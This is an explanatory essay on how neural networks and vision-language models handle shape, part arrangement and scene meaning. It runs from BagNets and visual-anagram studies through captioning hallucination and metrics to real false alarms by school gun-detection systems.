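Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks called BagNets to test how well a classifier can do with no information about arrangement. A BagNet processes small patches of a picture separately. It computes a score for every label in each patch, averages each label's scores over all the patches, and converts the averages into probabilities with softmax. The positions of the patches have no effect because an average does not depend on the order of its numbers.

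Suppose that a picture of a bicycle has three patches, and that they score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 for the label "bicycle":

(2.0 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 1.2

| Picture | First patch | Second patch | Third patch | Score for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | wheel, 2.0 | frame, 1.0 | saddle, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The same patches, scrambled | saddle, 0.6 | wheel, 2.0 | frame, 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Three loose wheels | wheel, 2.0 | wheel, 2.0 | wheel, 2.0 | 2.0 |

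The scrambled bicycle scores the same as the intact one, and a heap of wheels scores higher than either. In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph would create some new patches along the cuts, but the score still wouldn't depend on where the patches were.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard picture, placed the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels scored about 80%, matching AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in object recognition.

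Because each patch has its own score, the researchers could see which patches determined a label. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers often hold up their catch for photos. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture also contained slices of green cucumber.

BagNets show that a network can predict ImageNet labels with very little knowledge of how a picture's parts are arranged, but not that ordinary networks lack this knowledge. Of the ordinary networks Brendel and Bethge tested, VGG-16, from 2014, behaved most like a BagNet. When they scrambled photographs into texture-like versions that people found much harder to recognise, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Masking several distant parts of a picture at once also changed its scores by roughly the sum of the changes from masking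 each part alone, as it would in a BagNet. The scores of deeper networks depended more on combinations of distant parts, and the scrambling method did not work on them.

### Glass animals and rearranged violins

Configural information is the information in how parts are arranged. A face with the mouth above the eyes has all the right parts in the wrong configuration. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) looked for signs that trained networks use this information. They mainly tested VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

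Their first results did not fit a simple preference for texture well. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of something else, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five cases and the texture in four, so it usually matched neither. It labelled an aeroplane with otter fur a "hatchet". When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels, the shape label was more probable for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only three of 20 animals.

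The networks did worse still with 20 photographs of glass figurines. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet put the right label first for any of them, and VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". Neither network put the right label first for any of 40 outline drawings either. Plain black silhouettes were easier. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40, but for only seven when the same silhouettes were white on black and nine when they were red on white. VGG-19 was evidently using something about the edges of the silhouettes, though colour affected its answers in a way it would not affect a person's.

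To find out what VGG-19 was using to recognise silhouettes, Baker and colleagues took six it had recognised and altered each in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Separate groups of ten students viewed the two versions, seeing each image for one second.

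| Version of the silhouette | VGG-19: right label in top five | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Edges made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% |

This reversal is the clearest sign that the network relied on short stretches of contour and people on the whole outline. However, there were only six pictures, and rearranging the parts did affect the network. The probability of the correct label was on average 2.26 times as high for the intact versions. The jagged edges may also have misled the network, because VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs. A person who doesn't call a heap of violin parts a violin isn't wrong, either. One student wrote that they saw "some pieces of a broken guitar", an answer that a fixed list of labels doesn't allow.

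In 2022 Baker and James Elder published a more controlled version, which York University, where Elder works, presented as evidence that these networks lack human configural perception. The data for *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022) cover whole, fragmented and "Frankenstein" silhouettes. The researchers made each Frankenstein figure by cutting a silhouette in half across the middle, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. An animal's hind legs might then be directly below its head. These figures disrupted recognition far more in people than in the networks. The method is limited because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

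In contrast, the earlier paper *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape and predicted many human judgements of shape. Both sets of findings can be true if the networks had learned local shape, such as the curve of a handle, but not how the handle relates to the rest of the object. Baker and colleagues also point out that a network may hold information about overall shape that doesn't affect its answer because texture outweighs it, as the beach outweighed the cow's shape in the earlier calculation.

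### Do newer networks use arrangement?

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine possible categories, a network that guessed would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9).

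| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Both anagrams correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Both ViT networks are transformers, the design that uses self-attention, and they are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Yet one scored more than three times as high on the anagrams as the other. The shortcut account predicts that networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ in this way. The best of the 86 networks came close to human scores, and most of these top networks had learned by matching pictures with text or from unlabeled pictures.

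Retraining on repainted photographs had a large effect on how networks classified the cat with elephant skin, but it did little for the anagrams. A network can therefore rely less on texture without using the arrangement of parts. For example, it could switch from using an elephant's skin to using the curve of its trunk without relating the trunk to the legs.

Doshi and colleagues also found part of the mechanism by restricting self-attention in DINOv2, one of the high-scoring networks. When they let each small square of the picture receive information in the middle layers only from squares one or two steps away, the network's anagram score fell sharply. The score hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and left the distant squares. Recognising the anagrams thus depended on combining information from distant parts of the picture, which a BagNet cannot do.

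These results count against the idea that deep networks cannot see a whole. What they learn depends heavily on the task and the pictures. *Computational origins of shape perception* similarly reports that general-purpose models learned to perceive shape from video-like visual experience of the kind that human adults and newborn chicks have, and that the variety of connected views of an object was the main factor.

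### Hidden words and animals made of symbols

Vision-language models often contain the kind of image encoder that did well on the anagrams, so they might be good at assembling parts into a whole. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of these models. The name comes from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people see organised wholes in separate elements, such as a circle in a ring of dots.

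The benchmark has 2,813 pictures in 12 families, and 800 ordinary photographs of animals for comparison. In some families the answer is an animal drawn in keyboard characters or in sparse black and white patches. In others it is a word whose letters are formed by the objects in a scene, a mirrored sentence, or a famous face in an abstract portrait. The prompt described how the picture was made and what sort of answer to give. Each model had one attempt per picture and received credit only for a complete answer.

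On the ordinary animals the models averaged 78%. Across the 12 families they averaged 18.7%, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of 120 pictures. The overall figures conceal enormous variation:

| What the viewer has to find | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in black and white patches | 71% | 88% |
| Mirrored text | 37% | 79% |
| Animal drawn in keyboard characters | 69% | 47% |
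| Phrase hidden in a scene | 89% | 18% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 83% | 8% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80% | 5% |

The best model beat the human average in four families, including the puzzles made of black and white patches. Six of the 11 models did better on those pictures than on the original photographs, even though the pictures keep an animal's outline and remove nearly all its texture. A model that depended on texture, as VGG-16 did, should have failed on them. A follow-up with 16 new puzzles showed the same pattern. Three models averaged 83% on the black and white patches, against 57% for people, and solved none of the puzzles from three other families.

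Each person answered 60 questions, five from each family, so the human percentages in the table are rough, with each based on only 35 answers. The selection of pictures also favours people, because the researchers discarded any that human screeners could not recognise, keeping only 321 of the 800 animals drawn in characters. The models could not use tools to shrink or blur a picture, which is roughly what a person does by squinting, and the 11 models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026. Even so, a difference of 70 points or more on hidden words, phrases and animals is too large for a small sample to explain. Three models that took the same 60-question form as two of the participants scored between 18% and 30%, compared with 67% for those two people.

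Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 identified 45% of the animals drawn with text characters, and the later GPT-5.5 identified 1%. GLM-5V-Turbo, the best model overall, identified none and described a cow made of letters as a portrait of a person with long hair. These differences suggest that the models have several narrow abilities to group parts into wholes, which vary from model to model, rather than one general ability.

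### From shapes to situations

One GestaltBench picture shows a pink park bench under cherry trees in blossom. White ornaments on the bench form the word "Faith". GLM-5V-Turbo understood the spring scene and described the bench and seven ornate white objects, but did not report the word. A model could make the opposite error with the hospital photographs, recognising every shape in them without realising that the woman is going home.

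Both kinds of error could have the same cause. Suppose a system scores descriptions of a scene by averaging over its objects, much as a BagNet averages over patches. It would give the same description to a photograph of a nurse pushing a patient in a wheelchair and one of a patient pushing a nurse, because both contain the same objects. It would miss the configural information, which in a scene includes who is doing what to whom. If nurses do the pushing in nearly all the training pictures, the system could describe every such picture that way and still keep the loss low. Vision-language models' tendency to give large objects too much weight in their descriptions looks like a similar shortcut.

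That is an argument from analogy, and the direct evidence supports it only partly. Among the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, those with higher anagram scores also relied more on the object and less on the background when they labelled photographs (a correlation of 0.76). So sensitivity to arrangement goes with fewer errors of the cow-on-a-beach kind, although better training might cause both. The errors about position in Google's exam are also relevant, because a model that misplaces a person may misread what that person is doing. But Pu and colleagues found that a model can recognise the visible scene and still miss an animal hidden in it. The models' descriptions matched the style of the visible scene in at least 91% of cases, while no model named more than about 5% of the animals.

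None of these studies measured both abilities in the same models. A future study could test a set of models on anagrams and on pairs of photographs like the two from the hospital, controlling for general ability. If the models best at anagrams still described the man as bereaved in both photographs, better shape perception would not fix the problem.

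## How have machine descriptions of scenes gone wrong since 2012?

A written description tests a system's grasp of scene meaning more directly than a label does, because the system has to state what is happening. Captioning models of the 2010s often named the right objects but missed the event, and sometimes mentioned objects that were not in the picture. By 2025, the leading vision-language models seldom made either error in the most detailed comparison with people so far. It is harder to tell how much they still miss, partly because good ways of scoring descriptions came late.

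### A foot on the scale

On 9 August 2010, President Barack Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, weighed himself in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. As Eversberg (2024) recounts in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, Obama put a toe on the scale as a joke, and Pete Souza photographed it. Two years later the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, asked what a computer would need to know to understand this picture as a person does. His answer was a long list:

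| Kind of knowledge | What a viewer works out |
|---|---|
| The place | The people are in a hallway, and three mirrors make some of them appear more than once. |
| Identity | One man is Obama, recognisable from a few pixels and from the suits around him. |
| How people use objects | Another man's pose shows that he is on a scale, though the scale itself is barely visible. |
| Position in depth | Obama's foot is resting on the scale, not just near it in the flat picture. |
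| Physics | The extra force makes the scale show too high a weight. |
| What someone else can see | The man on the scale cannot see the foot and probably doesn't feel it. |
| What someone else will feel | People are self-conscious about their weight, so the number will confuse him. |
| Thoughts about thoughts | The onlookers are laughing because they expect his confusion. |
| Social roles | A president seldom plays this kind of trick, which makes it funnier. |

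The standard tests of 2012 required a label or a box around each object, and those tasks cover little of what is in this table. Karpathy doubted that more data and better training procedures would be enough for the rest. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience of the world.

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) presented *Flamingo*, a DeepMind vision-language model without a body, trained on text, pictures and videos from the web. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Roman Ring, one of its developers, used the Obama photograph in May 2022 to show how the model could answer questions about a picture.

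Answers in such a demonstration are hard to interpret because someone who asks why there is a foot on the scale has already pointed out the most important detail. Alayrac and colleagues acknowledge that Flamingo also sometimes gave answers that were likely given the text alone but wrong for the picture. It also guessed when the picture did not contain the answer.

The photograph's fame is a bigger problem. Flamingo's training data included about 43 million web pages, with each image kept at its place in the text. Karpathy's post has this form, with the photograph at the top and a full explanation of the joke below it. Others have copied the explanation, including Azerbayev (2023), whose lecture slides at Yale present it as a "CV Challenge". A model trained on such a page could explain the joke after recognising little more than the photograph itself. Nobody has shown that Flamingo did this,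 but it becomes more likely with newer models as more is written about the photograph.

A fairer test would compare a model's descriptions of the original photograph and an edited copy in which Obama's foot rests on the floor beside the scale. A model that still described the joke in the edited copy would be relying on the famous explanation, whereas leaving it out would show that the model had used the position of the foot. A new photograph of strangers playing the same trick would also help.

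### Captions that miss the event

Karpathy later built captioning models himself. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) printed three captions from a network he had designed with Fei-Fei Li. One mentions only a woman riding a horse on a dirt road, and another only some people on a beach. The third, "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport", was generated for a news picture of an airliner crashing in Taiwan. The network recognised the aeroplane but missed the crash, perhaps because aeroplanes close to the ground in its training photographs were nearly always parked.

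Lake and colleagues argue that the network failed because it lacked a causal model. In their view, people understand a scene by composing a story about what caused it, using what they know about physical forces and other people's minds. If one person blocks another's way to a box, for example, most viewers would call this hindering. But if the box contains something harmful that the second person doesn't know about, the same movement helps that person. A list of visual cues for "hindering" would need more and more exceptions to cover such cases, whereas a viewer who keeps track of what each person wants and knows can work them out.

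Three captions chosen as failures don't show how often the network failed, or that networks need a humanlike causal model to write good captions. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that a network trained on a huge number of examples might approximate an infant's reasoning about other people, but they thought it unlikely to understand or apply that knowledge as people do.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, in *Why AI Can't Properly Translate Proust—Yet*, describes a milder failure. He gave Microsoft's CaptionBot a family photograph of his wife's late grandfather with Matt Smith, who played Doctor Who on British television. CaptionBot named Smith, wrote that he was "standing posing for a picture", and added two smiley faces for the mood. This was correct, but a person who knew the programme would also notice Smith's costume, the rolled-up paper in his pocket, the paper cup in his hand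 and the Doctor's blue time machine behind him. She would conclude that Smith was on a tea break while filming on location, with a crew nearby.

Wooldridge uses the example to make two points. The first is that CaptionBot could not use the name "Matt Smith" to interpret the rest of the picture, a limit on its output that a later system could overcome. The second is that a viewer's understanding rests on her life, such as her memories of watching the programme with her children. Even an excellent caption could not show whether a system has anything comparable. Wooldridge says he is arguing only that understanding involves more than producing the right text for an input, not that machines can never understand.

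### Objects that are not there

Other captions mentioned things that were absent. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured this error in captions for COCO photographs. They compared the objects in each caption with those that people had marked in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions, treating words such as "player" and "person" as the same object. Their metric, CHAIR, has two forms:

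CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

For one photograph, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." There was no bench, so one of the three objects mentioned is absent. The caption scores 1/3 on the first measure and counts as a failure on the second. In the main test, depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned at least one absent object.

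To investigate the cause, the researchers trained two simpler networks. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted each word from the preceding words alone. A captioning model had described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The picture-only network predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only network ranked "fork" first. In a set of closely matched captioning models, those that hallucinated more also made more errors that matched the word-only network's predictions.

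The object that captioning models most often invented was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or the phrase "on top of". They also tended to mention an absent laptop when the image showed a cat. On average, the invented object was about the sixth word of a nine-word sentence, so the earlier words could have influenced the choice. One mistake could also lead to another. When researchers stopped a model from naming absent objects, the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time.

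This is good evidence that captioning models relied on what usually goes with similar pictures or phrases. The results on unfamiliar scenes also fit this explanation. When the test captions contained pairs of objects that never occurred together in the training captions, the share of one model's captions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still applies CHAIR to the long, detailed descriptions that vision-language models write. But CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object and does not account for omissions or events. "An airplane is parked on the tarmac" gets a perfect score for a photograph of a crash because the photograph contains an airplane.

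### What word overlap rewards

Developers in the 2010s mostly scored captions by their similarity to reference captions that people had written. Most of the standard metrics depended heavily on shared words. To see how this can go wrong, take the following reference for the Obama photograph:

"a man puts his foot on the scale while his colleague weighs himself"

It has 13 words. Precision is the share of a new caption's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the new caption. The F-score combines the two:

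F = 2 × shared words / (words in the caption + words in the reference)

| Caption | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a man stands on the scale while his colleague watches" | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/13 = 62% | 0.70 |
| "someone secretly adds weight to play a joke on a friend" | 2 | 2/11 = 18% | 2/13 = 15% | 0.17 |

The first caption misses the joke but scores four times as high as the second, which explains it. The second shares only the words "a" and "on" with the reference.

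Real metrics are more refined. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, ROUGE-L rewards shared words that come in the same order, and CIDEr gives more weight to rarer words. Counting sequences doesn't help in this example, because the first caption shares six of its nine pairs of neighbouring words with the reference and the second shares none of its ten. Using several references per picture makes it more likely that one will match a good caption's wording, but a caption gains nothing by explaining the joke if none of the reference writers mentioned it.

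Rohrbach and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. The caption with the imaginary bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", got 0.54. They also compared five models before and after extra training that directly rewarded high CIDEr scores. CIDEr rose for all five, but the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. In the worst case, that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2.

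Later metrics compare meanings instead of words. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for a word or sentence so that similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity of two lists, a and b, is their cosine:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. The metric BERTScore compares embeddings word by word.

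BERTScore is also flawed, because it gives some credit even to unrelated sentences. Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021) therefore rescaled it with the average for randomly paired sentences in *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, an early comparison of captions with human descriptions. They tested OSCAR, a leading captioning model of 2020, on COCO photographs and on film scenes of people interacting.

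| | COCO photographs | Film scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between two people's descriptions | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Similarity between OSCAR's and a person's | 0.42 | 0.21 |

On COCO, OSCAR's captions were more similar to people's captions than people's captions were to each other. This is probably because OSCAR had learned the typical style of COCO captions, and a typical caption is fairly close to everyone's. The result doesn't show that OSCAR understood the photographs better than people did. OSCAR's similarity score halved on the film scenes, where a typical caption is of little use.

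Researchers also still score machine descriptions by word overlap. *CaRGo-T* (2026), which tests a method for explaining visual jokes, reports BLEU scores between 0.02 and 0.03 and BERTScores between 0.85 and 0.89 for several versions of the method. All of them look very poor by BLEU and very good by BERTScore. In an example about high heels, the generated rationale and the reference answer make the same point, that people suffer for fashion, in mostly different words.

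### Nine models compared with people

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, avoided several of these problems. They collected results from 2019 onwards, which let them include early models that no longer run on current computers.

Half of the 200 pictures were a random sample from COCO. The other half were film frames that ten research assistants had picked because understanding them took some reasoning about social interactions or complex behaviour. In one frame, a nurse gives a laughing, yelping boy an injection.

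Twenty people recruited online described each picture. Another 50 people then voted on the descriptions. In each round they saw a picture with seven descriptions and picked the one that matched best. Five had been written for that picture, and two came from other pictures to catch inattentive voters. The description with the most votes became the gold standard. The next four became the top-ranked human baseline, and the last four the bottom-ranked one.

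Murlidaran and Eckstein scored each description by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the gold standard's. They did this separately with 3,072-dimensional embeddings from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. The scores agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with each other.

| | COCO photographs | Film scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Four captioning models, 2017–2022 | about level with the bottom-ranked people | well below the bottom-ranked people |
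| Five vision-language models, 2023–2025 | close to the top-ranked people | close to the top-ranked people |

The four older models were the Up-Down Captioner (2017), M2M and OSCAR (both 2020) and OFA (2022). The newer ones were GPT-4, Gemini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and a model the paper calls GPT4-o1. The gap between the two generations looks modest on COCO but much larger on the film scenes. For the injection scene, the 2017 model mentioned only a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while an OpenAI model of 2024 described a medical professional giving a young patient an injection.

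The newer models' training data might have included the film scenes or people's descriptions of them, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test with 100 similar pictures that nobody had posted online. The newer models again came close to human performance, and OFA, the only older model in this test, again fell well short. Because these pictures were not famous, this result avoids the problem that makes the Obama photograph such weak evidence.

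The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The newer models had instructions to make their "best guess of what might be happening" and to avoid objects that don't help a reader understand the scene. Three of the older models took no instructions, and OFA's only instruction was "Describe Image". These models had learned to write COCO-style captions, so their task was partly different. This might explain some of the omissions, but it cannot explain the invented or misidentified objects.

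The human baseline is each picture's top-ranked descriptions, the best of what 20 online workers wrote. Models that come close to it are therefore doing better than most of those workers, but not necessarily as well as a careful viewer with plenty of time.

### Five kinds of error

Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the errors into five types. They called an object relevant if it was in the picture and the gold standard mentioned it. The table gives their examples from the 2017 model and from Gemini. It also shows how similar descriptions with each type of error were to the gold standard on average, measured with Gemini's embeddings. Descriptions with no error averaged 0.71.

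| Error | 2017 model | Gemini | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: misses a relevant object | missed a flashlight | found it | 0.41 |
| Recognition: gives an object the wrong name | took a doorway for a mirror | took a wall lamp for a second gun | 0.41 |
| Hallucination: adds an absent object | added a frisbee | none in these pictures | 0.38 |
| Scene understanding: recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | left out the people | left out the hospital ward | 0.47 |
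| Spatial dependence: relies on different parts of the picture from people | relied on different parts | relied on similar parts | 0.56 |

The older models made the first four errors much more often on the film scenes than on COCO, while the newer models made few of them on either set. Descriptions with wrong or missing objects had the lowest similarity scores, but they came mostly from the weakest models and the hardest pictures, so other faults probably lowered their scores too.

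The researchers had to look for errors differently in the two generations of models. For the older models, they checked which objects the built-in detector had boxed and labelled. Since the companies behind the newer models don't disclose how they work, the researchers picked out descriptions that differed from the human ones and asked the model questions, such as whether the person next to the wall had an object in their hands. Because that question directs the model to the right place, a model that had overlooked the object at first might find it when asked, and its mistake would then count as a scene understanding error instead of a detection error.

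Spatial dependence is the one error that persists in the newer models. To measure it, the researchers covered about a third of each picture with a black patch, in three different positions, and collected new descriptions each time. If covering a region changes the description a lot, the describer was relying on that region. In one film scene, people flee a burning town while a woman looks back in distress. When one part of the picture was covered, the disaster disappeared from both the human and Gemini descriptions. The person wrote only that a woman was looking to the right in a busy street, and Gemini's description was similar. The 2017 model had missed the disaster even in the uncovered picture, which it described as people sitting in front of a building.

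Each picture gives three similarity scores for people and three for the model. The researchers counted an error when the correlation between the two sets was more than two standard deviations below the usual correlation between people. A correlation based on three numbers is very unstable, so some of these errors may be noise. The rest may not be mistakes either. A model that infers a fire from the smoke while people infer it from the flames has still understood the scene. The difference would matter more if the model were relying on something that only happens to appear with fires in films. Experiments that remove one object at a time are a better way to tell these cases apart.

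The category "scene understanding" covers only relevant objects that a model recognised but didn't mention, so it excludes descriptions that mention every object but get the event wrong. One of the paper's examples from COCO seems to contain such an error. A person described a large wave throwing a man backwards off his surfboard. The 2017 model wrote "A man riding a wave on a surfboard in the ocean", and the OpenAI model of 2024 described the surfer as "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". Murlidaran and Eckstein present these as similar to the human description. But if the person was right, both models missed the fall, just as Karpathy's network missed the plane crash. Neither model overlooked, misnamed, invented or left out an object, so neither description would count as an error under the first four categories.

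The human and model descriptions of the injection scene differ more subtly. The 2024 model identified the event correctly, but its description of the boy as "reacting energetically to the shot" could fit terror as easily as laughter. The human describer wrote that he laughed and yelped with pain.

The overall similarity score should reflect some of these differences because it compares whole sentences, but how much is uncertain. The check against human raters used captions from three of the older models, and those captions often got far more than one detail wrong. A score can match human ratings of such captions and still be poor at distinguishing a man riding a wave from a man falling off one.

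## What has happened when systems in use misread a scene?

When a school, technology company or taxi service acts on a system's output, a misread scene can result in armed police arriving or someone losing an email account, whereas a poor caption in an experiment only lowers a score. In an error of perception, the system misidentifies an object, for example by labelling a bag as a gun. In an error of meaning, it identifies the objects correctly but gets the situation wrong. People can then make further mistakes in handling the output.

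Companies seldom publish the design of their systems, so it is not always clear that a deep neural network was involved.

| Incident | Main error | Deep network? |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of crisps at a Maryland school, October 2025 | perception, then a person missed the cancellation | probably |
| Clarinet at a Florida school, December 2025 | perception, with a misleading costume | probably |
| A father's medical photographs, February 2021 | meaning, by software and human reviewers | yes |
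| Driverless taxi at a Los Angeles police stop, November 2025 | probably meaning | probably, though its role is unknown |
| Driverless taxi passing a school bus in Texas, January 2026 | a person's wrong answer | probably, but it did not give the wrong answer |
| Driverless taxis in a closed work zone in California, November 2026 | unknown | probably, though its role is unknown |

These cases became news because something went wrong, so they don't show how often such systems fail.

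### A bag of crisps

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Anyone at the picnic tables would have seen four teenagers talking and eating Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera footage for firearms, flagged a possible gun. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

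The local news site The Banner reported that an investigation by the state's inspector general for education found that the system had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip with something extending slightly beyond the fingers. Allen described the position as "two hands and one finger out", Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. If the software had learned from pictures of people holding guns, it may have used that hand position as a shortcut, but the published findings do not establish this.

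It is also unclear how easy the mistake was to make. An Omnilert spokesman told The Banner that the object in the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The company has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

Omnilert's monitoring staff checked the image and forwarded it to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

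According to the students, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel and handcuffed them. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the search.

People had corrected the software's error in about two minutes, but poor communication undid the correction. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them police. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, whose director argues that principals are not security experts. That arrangement might have kept the police from coming, even though the software would still have misidentified the bag.

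Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias because it does not consider race. That reasoning is weak, since a detector can make more errors with one group even if race is not an input. Comparing error rates between groups would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a question about the principal's judgment.

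The school system retrained its staff and the police in November 2025. On 7 November, the AI detection system reported another possible gun, at nearby Parkville High School. Police found no threat, Patch reported in *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). A year later, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They seek damages and an order halting use of the AI system until the schools and police have better checks and training.

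### Why most alarms are false

A gun detector can be right about almost every frame and still raise many false alarms. The school system says that its software uses more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose that it checks one frame a second from each of 7,000 cameras for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds:

7,000 × 36,000 = 252,000,000 checks a day

Suppose also that the software raises one false alarm per million checks. It classifies 99.9999% of harmless frames correctly but still produces 252 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a day, it would need an error rate of one in 252 million. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a bag that triggers one false alarm may trigger several in a row. A sensible system would combine these into a single alert, so there would be fewer than 252 separate alerts a day.

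To estimate how many alarms are real, suppose that one real gun appears on camera during a 180-day school year, and that both the software and the human reviewers always recognise it.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Real guns a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 45,360 | 1 | 1 in 45,361 |
| After reviewers discard 96% of false alarms | 1,814 | 1 | 1 in 1,815 |

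According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. He also found that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, then out of a hypothetical 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would have reached the schools and fewer than four would have required notifying the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. As Matthews points out, that goes beyond what the inspector general found, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

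The same arithmetic affects the alleged 90% probability. Suppose that half the pictures used to train a detector contain a gun, and that an object scores 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 10,000 objects that the detector examines in a school is a gun, the odds have to be adjusted, much as the beach changed the odds for the cow:

(9/1) × (1/9,999) ≈ 1/1,111

A score of 90% would then mean a chance of about 0.09%. Omnilert may correct for this, but a principal who reads "90%" on a phone is unlikely to do the calculation.

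Requiring a higher score before sending an alert would reduce false alarms, but the system would also miss more guns. Omnilert was in use at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate. The system did not detect his gun, reportedly because he was too far from the cameras.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, a system run by another company, ZeroEyes, sent an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, about a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon" held like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. As The Washington Post reported in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the officer went to the band room and found a student with a clarinet who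 was dressed as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One*. The police report, described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), adds that the boy was wearing a tactical vest.

Labelling the clarinet a weapon was an error of perception, but much of the rest of the alert was accurate. The boy was in camouflage, and he was holding something like a rifle. The school was holding a themed dress-up day, which was the best reason to doubt that he was an attacker. Staff and students knew about the dress-up day, but it may not have been visible in the image. If he had been carrying a toy rifle, a system could have recognised its shape correctly and still misjudged the situation.

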